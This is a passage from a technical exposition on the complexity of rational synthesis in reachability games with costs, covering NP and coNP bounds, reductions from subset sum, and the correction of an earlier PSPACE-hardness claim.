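5. Check that the play can continue forever from the last landmark without using a deleted vertex.

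The number of landmarks is at most the number of players plus the number of vertices, so the automaton has polynomial size. A bad outcome therefore always has a short certificate, so verification is in coNP. Brice and colleagues had already proved this without Parikh automata for games in which every edge has weight 1.

### Why verification is coNP-hard

Brice and colleagues prove that verification is coNP-hard when every edge has weight 1. Their reduction is based on satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. Verification is still hard when all weights are zero, a result that Bruyère and colleagues take from Grandmont's 2023 master's thesis. The following construction, with zero weights and no vertices for the system, shows why a reduction from satisfiability works. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", that must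 all be true.

One environment player chooses a truth value for each variable in turn by moving the token through a vertex for "true" or a vertex for "false". Its target is the starting vertex, so it has cost 0 whatever it chooses. Each clause has its own player, whose targets include the vertices that make the clause true. After the last variable, the token goes to the clause players one by one. Each can pass it on or send it to an exit, which is a target of the system and of all clause players. If they all pass it on, the token ends in a trap and the system never reaches its target.

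If the truth values make every clause true, all clause players have already reached a target and have no reason to use the exit. The play into the trap is then an equilibrium outcome with infinite cost for the system. If some clause is false, its player can avoid infinite cost in the trap by sending the token to the exit. So a bad outcome exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the system has no choices to make, the construction also shows that non-cooperative synthesis is coNP-hard when the number of environment players is unlimited.

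With a single environment player and a single given strategy, verification takes polynomial time. The algorithm computes the environment player's lowest cost in the product, keeps the moves compatible with this cost, and looks for the worst play for the system. If the play can repeat a loop that has zero cost for the environment player and positive cost for the system, the system's cost can exceed any threshold.

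This shortcut no longer works for a machine that permits many strategies. Bruyère and colleagues show this with the problem of splitting n whole numbers with total T into two groups of equal sum. The system puts each number into one of the groups, whose sums are a and b. The system's cost is then a, and the environment player's cost is nT − b. The environment player can instead exit at the start, with cost nT − T/2 for itself and 0 for the system. Let c = T/2 − 1. In a bad outcome, a must be at least T/2, and so must b, because otherwise the environment player would have exited. Since a + b = T, both sums are exactly T/2. A bad outcome therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split evenly.

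In this special case, a machine that describes many strategies makes verification harder, assuming P and NP differ. In the general case, both versions are coNP-complete, so the machine makes verification no harder. Bruyère and colleagues call this surprising. Verification is hard because it requires searching through possible responses. If the environment's strategies are also part of the input and every edge has weight 1, Brice and colleagues can check in polynomial time whether those strategies form an equilibrium.

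### Cooperative synthesis is in NP

The test reduces cooperative synthesis to finding a play that satisfies all the inequalities and costs the system at most c. The second half of the proof constructs the strategy from this play, so we don't need to search for it separately.

In the arena with L, the environment player's value at the start is 3, because it can get a cost of 3 at L and the system can prevent a lower cost at b by choosing y. The plays to L and through b to y each cost the environment player 3, and the play through b to z costs it 2, so all three pass the test. The play through a costs it 5 and fails. Among the passing plays, the one through b to y has the lowest cost for the system, so the best cooperative cost is again 2.

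A suitable play never has to be long. We can remove every cycle between one first visit to a target and the next. This never raises the players' remaining costs and leaves the coalition values unchanged, so the shorter play still passes the test. After the last target is reached, the play can end by repeating a simple cycle. If a player never reaches its target, all its vertices on the original play have infinite value. The shorter play visits only vertices from the original, so it passes the test for that player too. Bruyère and colleagues obtain a lasso of length at most (t + 3)|V|, where t is the number of environment players and |V| the number of vertices. For the three-player arena, this bound is 30.

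An algorithm can therefore guess a lasso of this length, compute the coalition values, and check the inequalities and the threshold in polynomial time. This puts cooperative synthesis in NP, and it is NP-complete even with one environment player. The same cuts would not work when searching for a bad outcome, because removing laps of a loop could lower the system's cost to c.

### Why the test does not solve non-cooperative synthesis

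One might try to solve non-cooperative synthesis by turning the test into a zero-sum game. The system wins a play if the play fails the test or costs the system at most c. The environment players work together to produce a play that passes the test and costs the system more than c.

If the system has a winning strategy in this game, the strategy is a solution to the non-cooperative problem, because all equilibrium outcomes pass the test. In the three-player arena with c = 2, the system wins by moving from v₁ to v₃, because the plays v₀ v₁ v₃ and v₀ v₂ v₄ each cost it 2 and the play v₀ v₂ v₅ fails the test.

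The converse is false. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample with three vertices, p, q and r, and win-or-lose objectives.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (start) | environment player | p, q | nobody |
| q | system | q, r | system |
| r | system | r | environment player |

Suppose the system announces that it will move from q to r. The environment player can then reach its target by moving to q, and it loses if it stays at p forever. In every equilibrium, therefore, the token eventually moves to q, where the system reaches its own target, so the announcement is a solution.

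Yet the system loses the zero-sum game. In the original arena, the environment player cannot force the token to r, because the system could stay at q forever. The environment player's coalition value at p is therefore infinite, so the play that stays at p passes the test. The environment player can produce this play, which never reaches the system's target, against any system strategy.

The play that stays at p is an equilibrium outcome if the system announces that it will stay at q, but not if the system announces the move to r. It passes the test because the test accepts any play that is an equilibrium outcome of some system strategy. The arena with L has the same problem. The play to L passes the test because the system could announce y, so the system loses the zero-sum game for every threshold. But if the system announces z, the environment player prefers b to L, and the system's cost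 is 4.

Whether a play is an equilibrium outcome under a particular strategy depends on what the strategy does on the branches the play does not take. A non-cooperative solution must be correct on all these branches at once, so non-cooperative synthesis must search for an entire tree of plays, whereas cooperative synthesis needs only a single play. Condurache and colleagues use tree automata for this search when each player either wins or loses.

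The gap between the two problems can be much larger for other kinds of preferences. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) considers games in which finite automata define the players' preferences between plays. In these games, cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete, but non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, even with only two players in total.

For reachability costs, verification can be used to find finite-memory solutions by going through all finite-state machines in order of size and verifying each one. This search finds a finite-memory solution if one exists, but never stops if there is none. Turning it into a decision procedure would require a bound, computed from the arena and the threshold, on how much memory a solution needs. Such a bound exists when the environment consists of a single player.

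## One environment player: a procedure in NP

When the environment consists of a single player, non-cooperative synthesis is in NP. Bruyère and colleagues show that every solvable instance has a simple solution. The system follows a short history as long as the environment player does, and switches to a strategy that needs almost no memory if the player deviates. The problem is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete. This result corrects the bounds that Bruyère and colleagues gave in 2024.

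The procedure uses two coalition values at every vertex v, Val₀(v) for the system and Val₁(v) for the environment player. It has four steps:

1. Accept if Val₀ at the starting vertex is at most c.
2. Otherwise, guess a history with fewer than 2|V| edges that visits both players' targets. Reject if it costs the system more than c. Let d be the environment player's cost on it.
3. Guess one outgoing edge for each of the system's vertices. The system will use these edges if the environment player leaves the history before reaching its target.
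4. For every edge by which the environment player can leave the history, check that the system has a good enough reply. Accept if it always has one.

A rejection applies only to the current guess. The answer to the instance is "yes" exactly when at least one guess passes.

### Equilibrium outcomes are the cheapest plays

Fix a system strategy σ₀, and let d be the environment player's lowest cost over all plays consistent with σ₀. Such a play is an equilibrium outcome if and only if its cost to the environment player is d. Since no other player responds to σ₀, the environment player can bring about any of these plays. It can therefore lower its cost by switching to another play exactly when its current cost is above d.

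So σ₀ is a solution exactly when every play that costs the environment player d costs the system at most c.

With two environment players, there is no single number like d. In the three-player arena from the earlier sections, for example, when the system announces the move from v₁ to v₂, player 1 has cost 3 in one equilibrium and infinite cost in others.

If d is infinite, the environment player never reaches its target under σ₀, so all plays are equally bad for it and all are equilibrium outcomes. The system's strategy must then meet the threshold in the worst case, which is possible only if Val₀ at the start is at most c. Step 1 accepts when this condition holds. Accepting is then correct whatever the value of d, because a strategy that meets the threshold against all behaviour meets it in every equilibrium.

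If step 1 does not accept, d is finite for every solution, so a minimum-cost play for the environment player reaches that player's target. The play also reaches the system's target, because the system's cost on it is at most c. Step 2 can therefore search for a history that visits both targets.

### Why a short history is enough

A minimum-cost play under a given solution may take many edges to reach both targets. However, if a solution with finite d exists, then so does one with a minimum-cost play that visits both targets within 2|V| − 2 edges. Proving this requires removing cycles from the play and also changing the system's strategy.

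A small arena shows why. The environment player owns the starting vertex p, where it can go round a loop or move to q. The system owns q and can move to a shared target g or to a dead end. All weights are zero. Suppose the system announces that it will move from q to g after exactly three laps of the loop, and to the dead end otherwise. The environment player's only good response is to make three laps and then move to q. Removing the laps gives the play from p through q to g, which cannot occur under the announced strategy because the system moves to the dead end after an immediate move to q. The new strategy must therefore treat an immediate move to q as the old one treated a move to q after three laps.

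In general, suppose the cheapest play revisits a vertex, and neither player first reaches its target on the cycle between the two visits. We remove the cycle by having the new strategy continue from the first visit as the old one did from the second. If the environment player had not reached its target before the cycle, its cost on the play falls from d to d − r, where r is the cycle's weight for that player.

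We have to check that the new strategy is still a solution. There are two kinds of plays to consider:

- **Plays that leave before the removed cycle.** They cost the environment player at least d, as before. If r is positive, they are now more expensive than the cheapest play and no longer matter. If r is zero, nothing has changed for them.
- **Plays that leave after the removed cycle.** Each of them costs the environment player r less than the corresponding play did under the old strategy, so none costs less than d − r. If one costs exactly d − r, the corresponding play was an equilibrium outcome under the old strategy and cost the system at most c. Removing the cycle cannot have raised the system's cost.

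If the environment player had already reached its target before the cycle, its cost does not change, and the same argument works with r = 0. If the system had already reached its target, its cost does not change either.

We repeat this until the play has no cycle before the first visit to either target, and none between that visit and the first visit to the other target. Each of these two parts has at most |V| − 1 edges, which gives the bound of 2|V| − 2. We have to treat the parts separately because a cycle that runs across both contains a first visit to a target, and removing the cycle could remove that visit.

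Unlike the length of a bad outcome in verification, this bound does not depend on the weights or on c.

### Checking every way of leaving the history

The system follows the guessed history at its own vertices. The environment player may follow it too, or leave it at one of its own vertices by an edge to some other vertex v. Let s₀ and s₁ be the total weights for the system and the environment player up to v, including the edge to v. The check depends on which targets the history has visited by the time the environment player leaves it.

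| Targets already visited | Condition for the guess to pass |
|---|---|
| neither | s₁ + Val₁(v) > d, or s₁ + Val₁(v) = d and the tie check below succeeds |
| the system's only | s₁ + Val₁(v) ≥ d |
| the environment player's only | s₀ + Val₀(v) ≤ c |
| both | none |

Suppose first that the history has visited neither target. Then s₁ + Val₁(v) is the lowest total cost the environment player can guarantee by leaving here.

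If the sum is less than d, the guess fails. The environment player can lower its cost by leaving, whatever strategy the system has announced, so the guessed history cannot be part of a play that minimizes its cost. If the sum is greater than d, the system can make leaving cost the environment player more than d. The resulting play is then not an equilibrium outcome, so its cost to the system does not matter. If the sum equals d, leaving may lead to another equilibrium outcome, and the system must keep its own cost at or below c there too.

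If the system has reached its target but the environment player has not, the system's cost is already final and at most c. The system then only has to prevent the environment player from finishing with a cost below d, since a cost of exactly d is acceptable.

If only the environment player has reached its target, its cost is fixed at d. No later move changes this cost, so every continuation is an equilibrium outcome. The system can no longer influence the environment player with threats or rewards, so it must reach its own target within the threshold however the environment player moves. The condition therefore uses Val₀ rather than Val₁.

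The test for equilibrium outcomes from the previous section would also detect the lower-cost departures but not ties, which can make a solution fail.

### Ties and tight edges

In a tie, the system can keep the environment player's cost at d or more but cannot force it above d. The system therefore needs a strategy under which its own cost is at most c in every play where the environment player's cost is exactly d.

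One way to find such a strategy is to track both players' running costs. Bruyère and colleagues did this in 2024 with an enlarged arena whose vertices record both costs and the targets already visited. It contains 4(c + 2)(d + 2) copies of each original vertex, or about four trillion if c and d are both one million. The corrected procedure avoids these cost counters by using the coalition values.

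Recall that outside the environment player's target, Val₁(u) is the largest of the sums w₁(u, u′) + Val₁(u′) if the system owns u, and the smallest if the environment player does. An edge from u to u′ is tight if its sum is equal to Val₁(u):

w₁(u, u′) + Val₁(u′) = Val₁(u).

After a tie, the environment player's total cost is exactly Val₁(v) below d. Moving along a tight edge reduces both this difference and the coalition value by the weight of the edge. As long as the play uses only tight edges, the difference stays equal to the coalition value of the current vertex, so the system does not have to track this difference.

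If the system takes an edge that is not tight, the environment player can guarantee a total cost below d, so the system must use only tight edges. If the environment player takes an edge that is not tight, the system can make that player's total cost higher than d. Therefore only plays that stay on tight edges can be dangerous.

To handle these, Bruyère and colleagues introduce an auxiliary total-cost game. It can be set up as follows:

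- The token moves only along tight edges between vertices with a finite value Val₁.
- The system pays its own weight on each edge, and tries to keep its total payment low. The environment player tries to make it high.
- The game stops when the token reaches a target of either player. The system then pays Val₀ of that vertex, which is zero if the vertex is in its own target.
- If the game never stops, the system pays the sum of all its weights, which may be infinite.

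Let Tot(v) be the lowest total payment that the system can guarantee in this game from v. The tie check succeeds if s₀ + Tot(v) ≤ c.

The last rule is necessary because the environment player can stop circling and go to its target. From every vertex in this game, it can still force the token there at a total cost of d or less. If the system's added cost exceeds its remaining budget while the token is circling, the environment player can then finish with a tie that costs the system more than c. Circling forever would not be an equilibrium outcome, since the environment player would never reach its target and would have infinite cost.

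For example, suppose the environment player leaves the history and moves to u, a vertex of the system. The system's cost can increase by 3 without exceeding its threshold, and the environment player's cost will reach d if it increases by 2. The vertex e belongs to the environment player, and r, s, t and q are targets of both players.

| Edge | Weight for the system | Weight for the environment player | Weight plus Val₁ | Tight? |
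|---|---|---|---|---|
| u to r | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| u to s | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| u to e | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| e to e | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| e to t | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| e to q | 0 | 3 | 3 | no |

The values are Val₁(u) = 2 and Val₁(e) = 1. The system's cheapest edge leads to r, but taking it would let the environment player finish at a total cost of d − 1, which that player would prefer to the guessed history. The edges to s and e are both tight, so they are equally effective at keeping the environment player's cost up. At e, however, the environment player can loop for free while each lap costs the system 1. After three laps the system's cost is 4, which is more than the threshold allows, and the environment player can still go to t and finish at a cost of exactly d. At s, the system incurs a cost of 1 and the game ends. So Tot(u) = 1, and the tie check succeeds.

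The same kind of loop explains why no threshold was achievable in the earlier example where the environment player could loop at the starting vertex. Any guessed history must eventually leave the loop. Staying in it forever is equally good for the environment player but makes the system's total cost infinite, so every guess fails whatever c is.

### One edge per vertex is enough

Step 3 guesses a memoryless strategy for ties, which consists of one tight edge for each of the system's vertices. To see that this is enough, let the system choose, at each of its vertices u, a tight edge with the smallest value of w₀(u, u′) + Tot(u′). This smallest value is Tot(u). At the environment player's vertices, Tot(u) is the largest such sum. Until the game stops, every edge that the token can take therefore satisfies

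w₀(u, u′) + Tot(u′) ≤ Tot(u).

Summing these inequalities along a play shows that, at every point, the system's total so far plus Tot of the current vertex is at most Tot of the starting vertex. Since Tot is never negative, the total so far never exceeds Tot of the starting vertex. The system therefore achieves its best total from every starting vertex at once, and the procedure can use the same guessed edges for all ties.

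This argument would not be enough in an ordinary shortest-path game, because the minimising player could choose edges that look optimal and still go round a zero-weight cycle forever without reaching its target. In the total-cost game, the system doesn't have to reach a target, because a play that follows tight edges forever gives the environment player infinite cost.

To check the guessed edges, the procedure removes all other edges from the system's vertices, so that only the environment player has choices left. If the environment player can reach a cycle with positive weight for the system before the game stops, the total can be infinite. Otherwise all remaining cycles have weight zero for the system, and the procedure can find the largest possible total in polynomial time by merging each group of vertices on common cycles into a single vertex.

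Fewer than 2|V|² edges leave the guessed history, and all the sums have polynomially many digits. Steps 1 to 4 therefore take polynomial time given the guessed history and edges, so the problem is in NP.

### Why the answer is always right

Suppose a guess passes all the checks. The system announces the following strategy:

- Follow the guessed history as long as the environment player does.
- If the environment player leaves before reaching its target, use the guessed tight edges. When it reaches its target, switch to a strategy that is optimal for the system in the worst case.
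- If the environment player leaves after reaching its target, use the worst-case strategy immediately.

The system can also punish the environment player by using tight edges, so it needs no separate strategy for that. When the system uses only tight edges, the environment player's accumulated cost plus Val₁ of the current vertex never decreases. If the environment player deviates at v, its remaining cost is therefore at least Val₁(v). For this to hold everywhere, the system must also move from any vertex where Val₁ is infinite to another such vertex.

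Under this strategy, the environment player cannot get a cost below d, because the checks have ruled out every departure that would allow it. The guessed history gives the player a cost of exactly d. Every other play in which the player's cost is d comes from a tie or from a departure after one of the targets, and in each case the checks guarantee that the system's cost is at most c. The strategy is therefore a solution.

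Conversely, suppose a solution exists and step 1 does not accept. The argument about cycles gives a solution with a short history that visits both targets, and the procedure can guess this history. The checks for cheaper routes and for departures after a target then succeed because of how the solution replies to each departure.

For ties, the argument must allow for a solution that depends on the whole history. As long as the play uses only tight edges, the solution must choose tight edges too, since otherwise the environment player could get a cost below d. The solution must also keep the system's total cost within c − s₀ in the total-cost game, since otherwise the environment player could finish with a tie in which the system's cost is too high. The best memoryless strategy does at least as well, so the tie check succeeds when the procedure guesses that strategy.

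### How much memory the system needs

If there is a solution, there is one with at most 2|V| + 1 memory states. The guessed history has at most 2|V| − 1 vertices, and one state per vertex records how far the play has followed it. Two more states record whether the system is using the tight edges or the worst-case strategy. If step 1 accepts, a single state is enough. The system therefore never has to count its cost up to c.

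The result depends on the weights being non-negative. Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2020) note that both players in a shortest-path game then have memoryless optimal strategies, but that memory matters when positive and negative weights are mixed. *To Reach or not to Reach?* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2014) gives a three-vertex example. The minimising player can move to the target on an edge of weight 0 or pass the token to its opponent. The opponent can move to the target on an edge of weight −W or return the token on an edge of weight −1.

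The minimising player can guarantee a cost of −W by passing the token W times, if necessary, and then moving to the target. Its cost is 0 if it moves there at once, and the play may never reach the target if it always passes the token. So it has to count to W, which takes a number of memory states exponential in the number of digits of W.

### The procedure on the arena with L

In the arena with vertices v₀, L, a, b, x, y and z, the environment player chooses at v₀ and the system chooses at b. The environment player's values are Val₁(a) = 4 and Val₁(b) = 2, because an opponent at b would choose y. If the environment player leaves a guessed history at v₀, it can guarantee a cost of 3 through L, 1 + 4 = 5 through a, or 1 + 2 = 3 through b.

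Let c = 4. Step 1 does not accept, because the environment player can move to L, where the system never reaches its target. Three histories reach both targets and then stop, and the procedure can guess any of them.

| History | System's cost | Environment player's cost d | Other routes from v₀ | Result for c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ a x | 2 | 5 | 3 through L, 3 through b | fails: L is cheaper |
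| v₀ b y | 2 | 3 | 3 through L, 5 through a | fails: tie with L |
| v₀ b z | 4 | 2 | 3 through L, 5 through a | passes |

The history through a to x fails whatever the system announces, because the system has no move on the route to L and so cannot raise the cost of that route.

The history through b to y ties with L. The total-cost game that begins at L stops immediately, because L is a target of the environment player. The system's cost is then Val₀(L), which is infinite. The tie check would therefore fail for any threshold.

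The history through b to z has no ties to check, and the system's cost on it is 4, which equals the threshold. The procedure therefore accepts and finds the strategy of announcing z.

Now let c = 3. Step 1 still does not accept, and the histories to x and y fail for the same reasons as before. The history to z fails in step 2 because its cost to the system is 4. Histories that stay longer at x, y or z give the same results, so no guess passes and the answer is "no".

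### An upper bound on the smallest threshold

The earlier search for the smallest achievable threshold c* doubled c until the answer was "yes", so it could run forever if no threshold was achievable. With one environment player, the procedure gives a bound that prevents this. If any threshold is achievable, then c* is at most 4|V|W₀, where W₀ is the largest weight that any edge has for the system.

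To see why, suppose a guess passes for some threshold, however large. The guessed history, or the part of it before a departure plus the departing edge, has at most 2|V| − 2 edges. A finite total in the total-cost game comes from a path without cycles of positive weight, so the path's edges contribute at most (|V| − 1)W₀. The final payment Val₀, if finite, is also at most (|V| − 1)W₀. So every sum that the checks compare with c is at most (4|V| − 4)W₀, and the same guess passes with c = 4|V|W₀. If step 1 accepts, the bound is lower, because a finite worst-case value is at most (|V| − 1)W₀.

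One can therefore first test whether the threshold c = 4|V|W₀ is achievable. If it is not, no threshold is achievable; otherwise, binary search finds c*. The arena with L has seven vertices and a largest system weight of 3, so the first test uses c = 84. Binary search then finds c* = 4 with at most seven more tests.

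## Why one environment player is already enough for NP-hardness

With one environment player, non-cooperative synthesis is in NP. Bruyère and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard, by a reduction from subset sum. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₘ add up to exactly a target T. The reduction turns the numbers into an arena in which the system can meet its threshold only by choosing numbers that add up to T.

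### From a list of numbers to an arena

Let A be the sum of all the entries. We can assume that T is at most A, since otherwise the answer is "no". The environment player owns only the starting vertex v₀, where it can move to an exit L or enter a row of m choices, one for each entry. The system makes all the choices in the row, which ends at R. L is a target of the environment player only, while R is a target of both players.

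The route from v₀ through the row to R has K = 2m + 1 edges, and the threshold is c = K + A − T. The weights are as follows, where vₘ₊₁ denotes R.

| Edge | Weight for the system | Weight for the environment player |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ to L | 1 | K + T + 1 |
| v₀ to v₁ | 1 | 1 |
| vᵢ to uᵢ | 1 | 1 |
| uᵢ to vᵢ₊₁ | 1 | aᵢ + 1 |
| vᵢ to dᵢ | 1 | 1 |
| dᵢ to vᵢ₊₁ | aᵢ + 1 | 1 |
| L to L, R to R | 1 | 1 |

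At vᵢ the system chooses which player's cost increases by the entry aᵢ. Going through uᵢ adds aᵢ to the environment player's cost, and going through dᵢ adds it to the system's own cost. The vertices uᵢ and dᵢ are needed because an arena has at most one edge from one vertex to another, so two routes from vᵢ to vᵢ₊₁ with different weights must pass through different vertices.

Let S be the sum of the entries added to the environment player's cost. The play to R then has cost K + A − S for the system and K + S for the environment player. Even if a system strategy depends on the history, it produces exactly one play to R and one value of S, because the environment player has no choices inside the row.

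If S < T, the environment player enters the row, because its cost there is K + S, which is less than its cost of K + T + 1 at L. The system's cost is then K + A − S, which is above the threshold. If S = T, the environment player still strictly prefers the row, and the system's cost is exactly c. If S ≥ T + 1, going to L costs the environment player no more than entering the row, so the play to L is an equilibrium outcome in which the system never reaches its target. An announced strategy is therefore a solution exactly when S = T.

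### The entries 2, 3 and 5

Take the entries 2, 3 and 5 and the required sum 5. Then m = 3, K = 7 and A = 10, so the threshold is c = 12 and the exit costs the environment player 13. A choice with sum S gives the costs (17 − S, 7 + S) at R, with the system's cost first. The system has eight ways to divide the entries.

| Entries charged to the environment player | S | Costs at R | Environment player's response | System's cost |
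|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (17, 7) | enters the row | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | (15, 9) | enters the row | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | (14, 10) | enters the row | 14 |
| 5, or 2 and 3 | 5 | (12, 12) | enters the row | 12 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | (10, 14) | goes to L | ∞ |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | (9, 15) | goes to L | ∞ |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 10 | (7, 17) | goes to L | ∞ |

With S = 3, the environment player enters the row, but the system's cost is 14, two above the threshold. With S = 7, the system's cost at R would be only 10, but the environment player goes to L, where its cost is 13 instead of the 14 it would have at R. Only S = 5 works, and the system can obtain it in two ways.

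With the same entries and a required sum of 6, the answer is "no". The threshold becomes 11 and the exit costs 14. Choosing S = 5 now gives the system a cost of 12, one above the threshold. The next possible sum is 7, which gives the environment player a cost of 14 on both routes. The player may therefore go to L, and a non-cooperative solution has to allow for that.

### What the system has to search for

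The environment player chooses once between two options, and adding up a few numbers is enough to predict the choice. The hard part is finding the right announcement. A list of 100 entries gives an arena with only 303 vertices, but the system can divide the entries in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

The system could stay within its threshold at R by adding every entry to the environment player's cost, or keep the environment player away from L by adding every entry to its own cost. Meeting both requirements is harder because the two costs at R always add up to 2K + A, so the system can lower its own cost only by raising the environment player's by the same amount. The threshold forces S to be at least T, and the exit forces it to be at most T.

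All weights in this arena are strictly positive, so the reduction does not use zero-weight loops, as several earlier examples do. The only cycles are the two loops at L and R, and every play reaches a target of the environment player within K edges. Hardness therefore does not depend on long plays or on the environment player being able to delay at no cost.

### The same squeeze in cooperative synthesis

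Cooperative synthesis with one environment player is NP-hard for a similar reason. Bruyère and colleagues reduce from bi-partition, the problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. If the total A is odd, the answer is "no", so suppose it is even. The environment player again chooses between an exit L and a row in which the system assigns the cost of each entry to one of the two players. This time there is no basic cost of 1 per edge, so the costs at R are A − S for the system and S for the environment player. The environment player's cost at L is A/2, which is also the threshold.

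The system's cost at R is within the threshold only if S is at least A/2. The play to R is an equilibrium outcome only if S is at most A/2, because otherwise the environment player would have a lower cost at L. For the entries 2, 3 and 5, the threshold and the exit cost are both 5. The system can charge the environment player either for 5 or for 2 and 3, and both players have a cost of 5 in each case.

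The exit cost differs between the two reductions because the two problems treat ties differently. When S = A/2, the environment player has the same cost at L and at R. A cooperative environment player goes to R, so the tie is harmless. In non-cooperative synthesis, the tie would invalidate the solution, and keeping this exit cost would make the answer "no" for every list. In the subset-sum arena, the exit therefore costs one unit more than the play with the required sum.

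That extra unit would make a reduction to cooperative synthesis incorrect. In the example with required sum 6, the system can choose S = 7, and a cooperative environment player will break the tie in favour of R. The system's cost is then 10, within the threshold of 11, although no subset of 2, 3 and 5 has sum 6.

### Large numbers make the problem hard

If all the weights in the subset-sum arena were zero, the arena would no longer encode sums. L and R would cost the environment player the same, and no announcement could rule out L. More generally, *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) proves that non-cooperative synthesis with win-or-lose reachability aims takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, even if they move simultaneously.

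Small weights alone do not make the one-player problem hard either. Suppose a list has 100 entries, none larger than 1,000. It has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets but at most 100,001 different sums, so a program can go through the entries one at a time and store the set of sums reachable so far. For the entries 2, 3 and 5, this set grows from {0} to {0, 2}, then to {0, 2, 3, 5}, and finally to {0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10}. If each of the 100 entries has 100 binary digits, the set can become far too large to store.

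The same method works for every arena with one environment player. An algorithm can use the enlarged arena with running costs that Bruyère and colleagues used in 2024. It can try each possible value d of the environment player's lowest cost, look for a suitable play and check every deviation from it.

These checks are ordinary reachability and safety games, solvable in time polynomial in the size of that arena. The number of values of d to try is at most proportional to |V| times the largest weight. So if the weights and the threshold are bounded by a fixed power of |V|, the procedure takes polynomial time.

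The problem is therefore weakly NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-complete but hard only when the numbers may be exponentially large compared with the length of the input, which binary notation allows. For example, an instance may be manageable if its costs are whole minutes up to a few hours, but may not be if they are in nanoseconds. This applies to a single environment player. When the number of environment players is unlimited, the problem is hard even with zero weights, as the earlier construction with one player per clause shows.

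### The claim of PSPACE-hardness in the 2024 version

In the version published at CONCUR 2024, Bruyère and colleagues stated that the problem with one environment player is in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard. Their hardness proof, given in the long version of the paper, used a game in which two opponents, a builder and a spoiler, alternately pick one of two given numbers. The builder wants the final sum to be exactly T, and the spoiler wants any other sum. Deciding whether the builder can force the sum T is PSPACE-complete.

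In the corresponding arena, the environment player made the spoiler's picks and the system made the builder's. Each number P that either one picked added P to the environment player's cost and T − P to the system's. There were 2n picks in total, and the threshold was (2n − 1)T. The environment player could also leave at the start for an exit L, which cost it T + 1 and prevented the system from ever reaching its target.

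A winning strategy for the builder gives the system a solution, but the proof of the converse contained an error. It relied on the claim that under a solution no play to R can cost the environment player more than T, since L would otherwise be an equilibrium outcome. This claim fails if the environment player could have brought its cost below T + 1 by picking differently earlier, because then neither that play to R nor the exit to L is an equilibrium outcome.

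A game with two picks is enough to show the gap. Let T = 5, let the spoiler pick 2 or 3, and let both of the builder's numbers be 3. The spoiler wins by picking 3, because the sum is then 6. In the arena, the threshold is 5 and the possible plays have these costs:

| Environment player's choice | System's cost | Environment player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| exit to L | ∞ | 6 |
| pick 2 | 5 | 5 |
| pick 3 | 4 | 6 |

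The environment player picks 2, because this has a strictly lower cost than any other pick, and the system meets its threshold. The answer to the synthesis problem is therefore "yes", although the builder loses the number game. The spoiler can pick any number without penalty, whereas the environment player's picks have costs, and it avoids those with higher costs. The subset-sum reduction does not have this gap, because the environment player's only choice comes at the start.

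The problem is now known to be NP-complete, so the old upper bound is true but weaker than necessary. The old lower bound could hold only if NP equals PSPACE, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

Copies of the conference version still contain the old claim, so anyone looking up the result needs to check which version they have. The two versions also differ on the three-player arena with targets at v₁, v₃, v₄ and v₅.

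| Question | CONCUR 2024 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity with one environment player | in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard | NP-complete |
| Complexity with two environment players | EXPTIME-hard | EXPTIME-hard |
| Does announcing the move from v₁ to v₂ solve the three-player arena? | yes, for c = 3 | no, for any threshold |

The older text treated all strategies in the three-player arena as memoryless because the graph's only cycles are the loops at its ends. It therefore omitted the equilibrium with outcome v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅, in which player 2's move at v₂ depends on the route taken to v₂.

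## Several environment players who only win or lose

The procedure for one environment player relies on equilibrium outcomes being that player's lowest-cost plays. With several environment players, whether a play is an equilibrium outcome depends on what each of them can force against all the others. When every player has a win-or-lose objective, an algorithm published by Condurache and colleagues in 2016 can keep track of this for any number of players. For reachability objectives, the algorithm needs only polynomial space, and they also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so the problem is PSPACE-complete.

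### A strategy as a tree

Once the system has announced a strategy, the histories that can still occur form an infinite tree. The root is the starting vertex. A history that ends at one of the system's vertices has a single child, which the strategy determines. A history that ends at an environment player's vertex has one child for every outgoing edge. The infinite branches are exactly the plays consistent with the strategy.

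A history on a branch where environment player i loses is a good deviation point for player i if, from that history on, player i has a strategy that wins against the announced strategy whatever the other environment players do. Condurache and colleagues prove that the announced strategy is a solution if and only if, on every branch, the system wins or some environment player has a good deviation point.

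The proof follows the one for the test based on coalition values, except that the system keeps to its announced strategy even while the others punish a deviation. The earlier test lets the system use any strategy to punish, so it gave the wrong answer in the arena with p, q and r.

The three-player arena from the earlier sections shows both cases if we treat its targets as win-or-lose objectives. If the system announces the move from v₁ to v₃, the tree has three branches. The system wins on v₀ v₁ v₃ and v₀ v₂ v₄. It loses on v₀ v₂ v₅, but so does player 2, which could have won by moving from v₂ to v₄. The history v₀ v₂ is therefore a good deviation point, and the announcement is a solution. If the system instead announces the move from v₁ to v₂, it loses on the branch v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ while both environment players win. Neither of them has a reason to deviate, so the announcement fails.

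### What the automaton guesses

Whether a player can force its objective from some history depends on the whole tree below that history. Condurache and colleagues handle this with a tree automaton, which reads a tree from the root downwards. At each node, the automaton uses the node's label and its current state to determine which state to send to each child. Its rules may allow several choices, and it accepts the tree if some series of choices satisfies an acceptance condition on every branch.

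Here the choices are guesses about who can win. Besides the current vertex, the state contains two sets of environment players, both empty at the start:

- **W** contains the players that, according to the guesses so far, have a winning strategy from the current history.
- **D** contains the players for which, according to the guesses so far, the branch has already passed a good deviation point.

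At the system's vertices the sets stay the same. At a vertex of environment player i, only the status of player i can change:

| Player i is in | What happens at the successors |
|---|---|
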